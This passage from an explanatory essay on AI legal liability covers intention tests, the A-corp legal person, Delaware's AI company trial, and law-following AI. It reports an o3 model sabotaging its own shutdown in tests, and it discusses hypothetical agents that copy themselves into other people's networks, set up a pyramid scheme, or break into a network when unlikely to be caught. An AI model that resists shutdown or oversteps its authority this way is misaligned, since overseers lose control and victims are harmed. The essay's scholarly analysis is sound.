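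The two approaches can be combined. If a test shows that a car tends to drive at people, the result is strong evidence that the manufacturer was careless to sell it. A court could use that evidence while agreeing with Ayres and Balkin that the car has no intentions. The tests are harder to replace in criminal law. Ayres and Balkin propose the same reasonableness standard for rules that would require a person to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, but they develop the proposal in detail only for defamation and copyright. Sending an executive to prison because her company's precautions were unreasonable would need a better justification than the fact that software can't have a guilty mind.

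### The situation around the machine

Jerrold Soh, a law professor in Singapore, objects to looking for purposes inside machines at all. In *Attributing Legal Consequences to and from AI Systems*, he draws on attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. If a student fails a test, people can blame her disposition, by calling her lazy or slow, or her situation, such as a badly designed test or trouble at home. Psychologists generally agree that people overrate disposition, or "see the actors and miss the stage", a phrase Soh takes from the legal scholar Jon Hanson. People do this even with objects, and Soh gives the example of a volleyball that has been given a name and a drawn-on face.

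Soh finds the same habit in court. Judges who decided search engines were not liable for defamatory results tended to emphasise that web-crawling robots had done everything, while those who thought the companies could be liable emphasised that the software was working as its developers had designed it to. Soh prefers the second description. He thinks the supposed problem of machine autonomy largely disappears because a system's training data, code and operating environment determine what it does, and people control all three.

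Applied to machines, this argument would also rule out intention in people, since genes and upbringing shape them too, yet courts still ask what a defendant meant to do. Controlling what goes into a machine also doesn't give anyone control over what it does. Matthias's robot dog learned to gallop in a situation that people had built, but none of them had chosen galloping. Soh's warning is more persuasive as advice about where to look, because a court that spends weeks on a car's intentions may have little time left to examine the people who deployed it.

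Mukherjee and Chang would answer that they examine the machine to find those people. Chiappetta and Mahari would answer that developers choose to build intentional behaviour. Cano Córdoba's method takes some account of the situation, because changing the weather and moving the truck helps separate what the car tends to do from what conditions on the street forced it to do.

But the method varies only what the analyst has put into the model. In the Tempe crash, Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking. An analyst might exclude from Π the policies that use this braking, because Uber's software had no access to it. The lowest possible probability of a collision would then be higher, and the car would seem to have had less choice. If she included those policies, the car would look more dangerous than if she left them out. Either way, the intention quotient would not show that people at Uber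 had decided to disable the braking.

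## Making an AI system a legal person

Every test for intention assumes that a court knows which machine to test. A car is easy to identify because it has a number plate and can only be in one place at a time, but an AI agent can run as thousands of copies, take on new instructions halfway through a job and share its memory with other agents. *How to Count AIs*, a March 2026 paper by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, proposes a new kind of legal person to deal with this. The algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, would be a company owned by people and run by AI systems.

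### Which AI did it

The paper opens with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets her AI assistant speed up her internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, sends out cheap open-source agents and deals with a crowd-sourced mapping service. Three months later, FBI agents tell her that her home network has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. By then the open-source agents no longer exist. An agent that approved one of the connections had identified itself as a version of her assistant, but nobody admits to running it.

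It isn't obvious how many AI agents there are in this story, because the number depends on whether we count models, copies or conversations. Victims mainly need to trace each action to a person, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence AI agents directly, because the people who use agents can't watch everything they do. That requires thick identity, which means dividing AI systems into lasting units that each pursue a consistent set of goals.

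The example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, shows why the division matters. If Anna always takes the punishment for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to behave. But if both twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, a court has to punish both. Copies of a model could resemble the twins in either case.

There is a little evidence on whether AI models treat a copy's survival as their own. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed and they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models do see a copy's survival this way, although the more dramatic wording may have increased resistance for other reasons.

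### How an A-corp would work

Like other companies, an A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The proposal works as follows:

1. A person registers the A-corp and discloses that she owns it. A registry records its unique number and the public half of a digital key.
2. She gives the private half of the key to an AI manager, which can then spend the A-corp's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits.
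3. The manager gives other agents tokens with narrower powers. One copy might be able to inspect network settings without changing them, and another to spend up to $100.
4. Businesses check an agent's signature against the registry before they deal with it.
5. The law treats anything an agent does with a valid key or token as the A-corp's own act.
6. The A-corp pays any damages from its own assets. Its owner can lose what she put in, but ordinarily no more.

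OpenAI could have argued that a human hacker on its staff was acting outside the scope of her job. Under the fifth rule, an A-corp couldn't disown one of its agents in this way, because the agent would have no separate legal identity.

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to behave well because an AI agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal is, and an A-corp that harms people loses both. The manager therefore has a reason to take precautions, and to give wide powers only to agents that share its goals. Some managers will trust the wrong agents, but their A-corps will run out of money and disappear. Each surviving A-corp should act like a single agent with consistent goals, without anyone having to work out how many AI systems it contains.

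This is an ingenious way around the counting problem, but it works best when agents identify themselves. An agent must identify itself to buy something from a business that checks, but not to break into a network that still uses a default password. Arbel and colleagues accept that some agents will lie about who they are, and that a pedestrian cannot check the credentials of a vehicle that hits her. They therefore think the law should eventually require agents to use A-corps for any economically significant action, and require businesses to check that they do. If companies that sell computing power also had to check, investigators could at least ask them who had paid to run an intruding agent.

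The incentive also depends on the manager having a reason to keep the A-corp going. An agent whose only goal is to finish a job by midnight has little reason to prevent the A-corp from going bankrupt afterwards.

### A cyclist sues

Suppose an A-corp delivers parcels in a driverless van, which knocks down a cyclist whose lost earnings and medical bills total $200,000. She traces the A-corp through the van's number plate and sues it for negligence. Unlike software, an A-corp could owe her a duty of care. The court might compare the van's driving with a careful human driver's. The A-corp couldn't defend itself by showing that one of its agents had ignored the manager's instructions.

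The cyclist wins, but the A-corp has only $80,000. A court could make the owner pay the other $120,000 if she had given the A-corp too little capital, mixed its money with her own or used it to hide a fraud. She and the developer could also each be liable for their own carelessness. If neither of them had done anything wrong and nobody had insured the van, the cyclist would bear the rest of the loss.

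The shortfall weakens the A-corp's incentive to be careful as well. Suppose that the manager could have saved $5,000 by skipping a brake inspection, and that this would have raised the probability of the crash by 5 percentage points. The expected cost to the A-corp is

> expected cost = *p* × min(*H*, *K*)

where *p* is the added probability, *H* is the harm and *K* is what the A-corp owns. The expected harm to the cyclist is 0.05 × $200,000 = $10,000, so the inspection is well worth $5,000. But the A-corp can't lose more than it has. Its own expected cost is 0.05 × $80,000 = $4,000, so it gains by skipping the inspection. It would need assets of at least $100,000 before that stopped being true.

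Bankruptcy would also end the A-corp's future business, which makes the real incentive somewhat stronger. Any company with little money has the same problem, and legislators often respond by requiring insurance or minimum capital. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would encourage people to register their agents, but they would extend the owners' liability if this proved necessary.

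### Electronic persons, bans and a trial in Delaware

The European Parliament suggested something similar in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter to the Commission the following year. They thought the proposal overestimated what robots could do, and pointed out that a company has people directing it. Mukherjee and Chang cite 2019 recommendations to the Commission that AI systems should not become legal persons and that existing people and companies should be liable for them. In 2020 the Parliament also took the position that AI systems have no legal personality. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) found that AI systems are legally objects, without rights or duties, everywhere the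 law has addressed the question.

Some American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) count at least four such states in *The Rights Monster*. Kentucky may join them. In September, James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that state representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability.

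Delaware, where many American companies register, is considering a new kind of company that AI agents would manage from day to day. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes the plan for these "artificial intelligence companies". Each would keep a log of its activities and have a single owner, who would have to give it enough capital. The owner would not be liable for the company's debts unless she had underfunded it or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. A committee would decide which companies could join a supervised trial, and the programme would end after 30 months. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state and Nay runs the company leading the project, so both have a stake in the plan. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that legislators will not consider the plan until 2027.

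A ban on AI personhood might not stop an AI agent from running a company, because the company would be the legal person. Bayern (2019) argues that American law on limited liability companies is so flexible that software can already obtain basic legal personhood, or something very close to it. To stop this, legislators would also have to prevent AI systems from managing companies, as the sponsors of a 2025 Ohio bill wanted to do.

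### A shield for the makers

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made an influential case against electronic personality in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accepted that legislators could make a machine a legal person, but thought it unnecessary and open to abuse. A manufacturer could give its riskiest work to a machine with few assets and leave the victims to sue the machine. An A-corp would be a separate legal entity, unlike Air Canada's chatbot, for which the tribunal in *Moffatt* dismissed that idea.

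Delaware's plan has attracted the same criticism. Jenkins (2026), writing on a website for corporate lawyers, asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He adds that the commentator Ann Lipton doubts whether the new companies would provide the intended protection.

Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, replies that nobody can use a machine's responsibility to escape their own if the law holds its makers responsible too. This is a good defence of personhood, but not of limited liability, which exists to protect owners. Legislators could create A-corps and make their owners pay whatever the A-corps could not. The cyclist would then recover all her losses if the owner was solvent, although fewer people might choose to own an A-corp.

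Hoel and Aguirre object more broadly because they fear that companies run entirely by machines would be a step towards AI systems with enough rights and power to push people aside. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could tax A-corps and limit what they do, and that people would still have the vote. This answer may underestimate how much political influence a rich company can have without voting. The two sides agree about registration. Hoel and Aguirre want developers to register AI systems, and they also want a record of the systems' decisions that people can read in court.

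### Punishing something that feels nothing

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) doubts that anyone can usefully punish an AI agent. If a court banned one copy, its user could open a new chat window and start again. If it banned the whole model, it would punish copies that had done nothing wrong. Krook also compares AI agents to psychopaths, who may promise to reform but feel no guilt.

An A-corp deals with the first problem fairly well, because a new copy would have no money of its own. Arbel and colleagues also deny that they are treating machines as people. They claim only that an AI agent will change its behaviour if a fine gets in the way of its goal, not that it fears the fine. In their online simulation, readers can change the legal penalties and see how language models respond. This can show that a model takes account of a penalty it has just read about, but it is weak evidence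 of what an agent would do over several months if it expected nobody to catch it.

Supporters of personhood often point out that companies are legal persons and have no feelings either. Hoel and Aguirre trace this idea to Pope Innocent IV, who is traditionally credited with explaining around 1250 how a monastery could have rights without having a soul. Waltermann argues that law is a human construction, so lawmakers can treat something as an agent whether or not it "really" is one.

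She is right that they can, but companies are a weaker precedent than they seem. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) notes that companies are groups of people, and *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) observes that the law regulates companies by regulating the people who act for them. A fine on an ordinary company works because its managers and shareholders want to avoid it, whereas a fine on an A-corp has to influence the company through its AI manager's goals, or through an owner who may have little idea what the manager is doing.

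Fines might still deter harm and compensate victims, but they would be a poor substitute for blame. If an A-corp's van killed a child, the parents could bankrupt the A-corp without anyone having understood that killing the child was wrong.

### AI agents that hire people

Krook mainly discusses AI agents that commit crimes by hiring people. A website called RentAHuman already lets agents advertise physical jobs. In February 2026, for example, one agent posted a job for someone to meet its user at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi.

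In one of Krook's scenarios, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people online to establish a company and organise meetings. The user never intended a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and each person it hired may know only about their own job. If so, nobody is guilty of the crime, even though its victims have lost money.

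Krook considers five scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired people would be liable. Of the 20 answers, one is clearly yes, nine are no, and ten depend on what the person knew or intended or whether they were negligent. However, five of the nine noes are for the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario, so the count overstates the gap in liability. The most serious cases are those where the user meant no harm or can't be identified.

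A-corps would help most when the user is unknown. If hiring websites had to check credentials, the police could follow an agent's payments to its A-corp and then to the owner. Victims of the pyramid scheme could also sue the A-corp, though they would recover only what it still had.

Personhood would do much less to establish guilt. As Krook explains, English courts look for a company's state of mind in its senior people, and an A-corp might have no such people. So a prosecutor would still need a way to test whether the machine intended the crime, and the user would still not have intended it.

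Krook thinks A-corps would make AI agents easier to trace but would leave "some holes". He would rather make users and hired people strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for risks to society as a whole. This would close much of the gap without making any machine a legal person, but courts could then convict people who meant no harm. That seems especially harsh on someone who accepted a small job online, unless the danger was well known.

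### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues' narrower proposal, law-following AI, would place legal duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that refuse to break the law, at least in high-stakes work such as government. The agents would not need to own anything, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls the arrangement "legal actorship without legal personhood" because the agents would have duties but no matching rights.

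Earlier writers imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can now read and reason about laws in ordinary language. An agent could look up the relevant statute, follow changes in the law and consult a lawyer about a hard case. O'Keefe and colleagues are most concerned about governments using AI agents, since an official can refuse an unlawful order but an agent built only to be loyal would carry it out. Victims often can't sue, because legal immunities protect the state and its officials.

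If such duties had applied in July 2026, a court might have been able to find that OpenAI's agents broke the law even though nobody at the company intended it. But the court might again have needed a test for intention, and the finding alone would not have compensated Hugging Face.

| Proposal | What was done? | For what reason? | Was it wrong? | Who answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp | Partly, through signed records | Not answered | In civil claims, but criminal intent remains a problem | The A-corp, and sometimes its owner |
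| Delaware's company | Partly, through its activity log | Not answered | Left to existing law | The company, and sometimes its owner |
| Electronic personality | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered | The robot |
| Law-following AI | Not answered | Not answered | Yes, by the law that binds the agent | Left to other rules |
| State bans on personhood | Not answered | Not answered | Left to existing law | People and existing kinds of company |

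An AI manager whose only goal was to protect its A-corp's money might break into a network if it was confident of not being caught. A law-following agent would still refuse, so it is much more attractive if developers can build one. *The Law-Following AI Framework* doubts that they can do so reliably, because training produces behaviour that nobody can reduce to fixed rules. An agent that misreads routine instructions, as OpenAI's did, could also misread a statute. Legislators who imposed legal duties on agents would still have to decide who pays when an agent breaks them.
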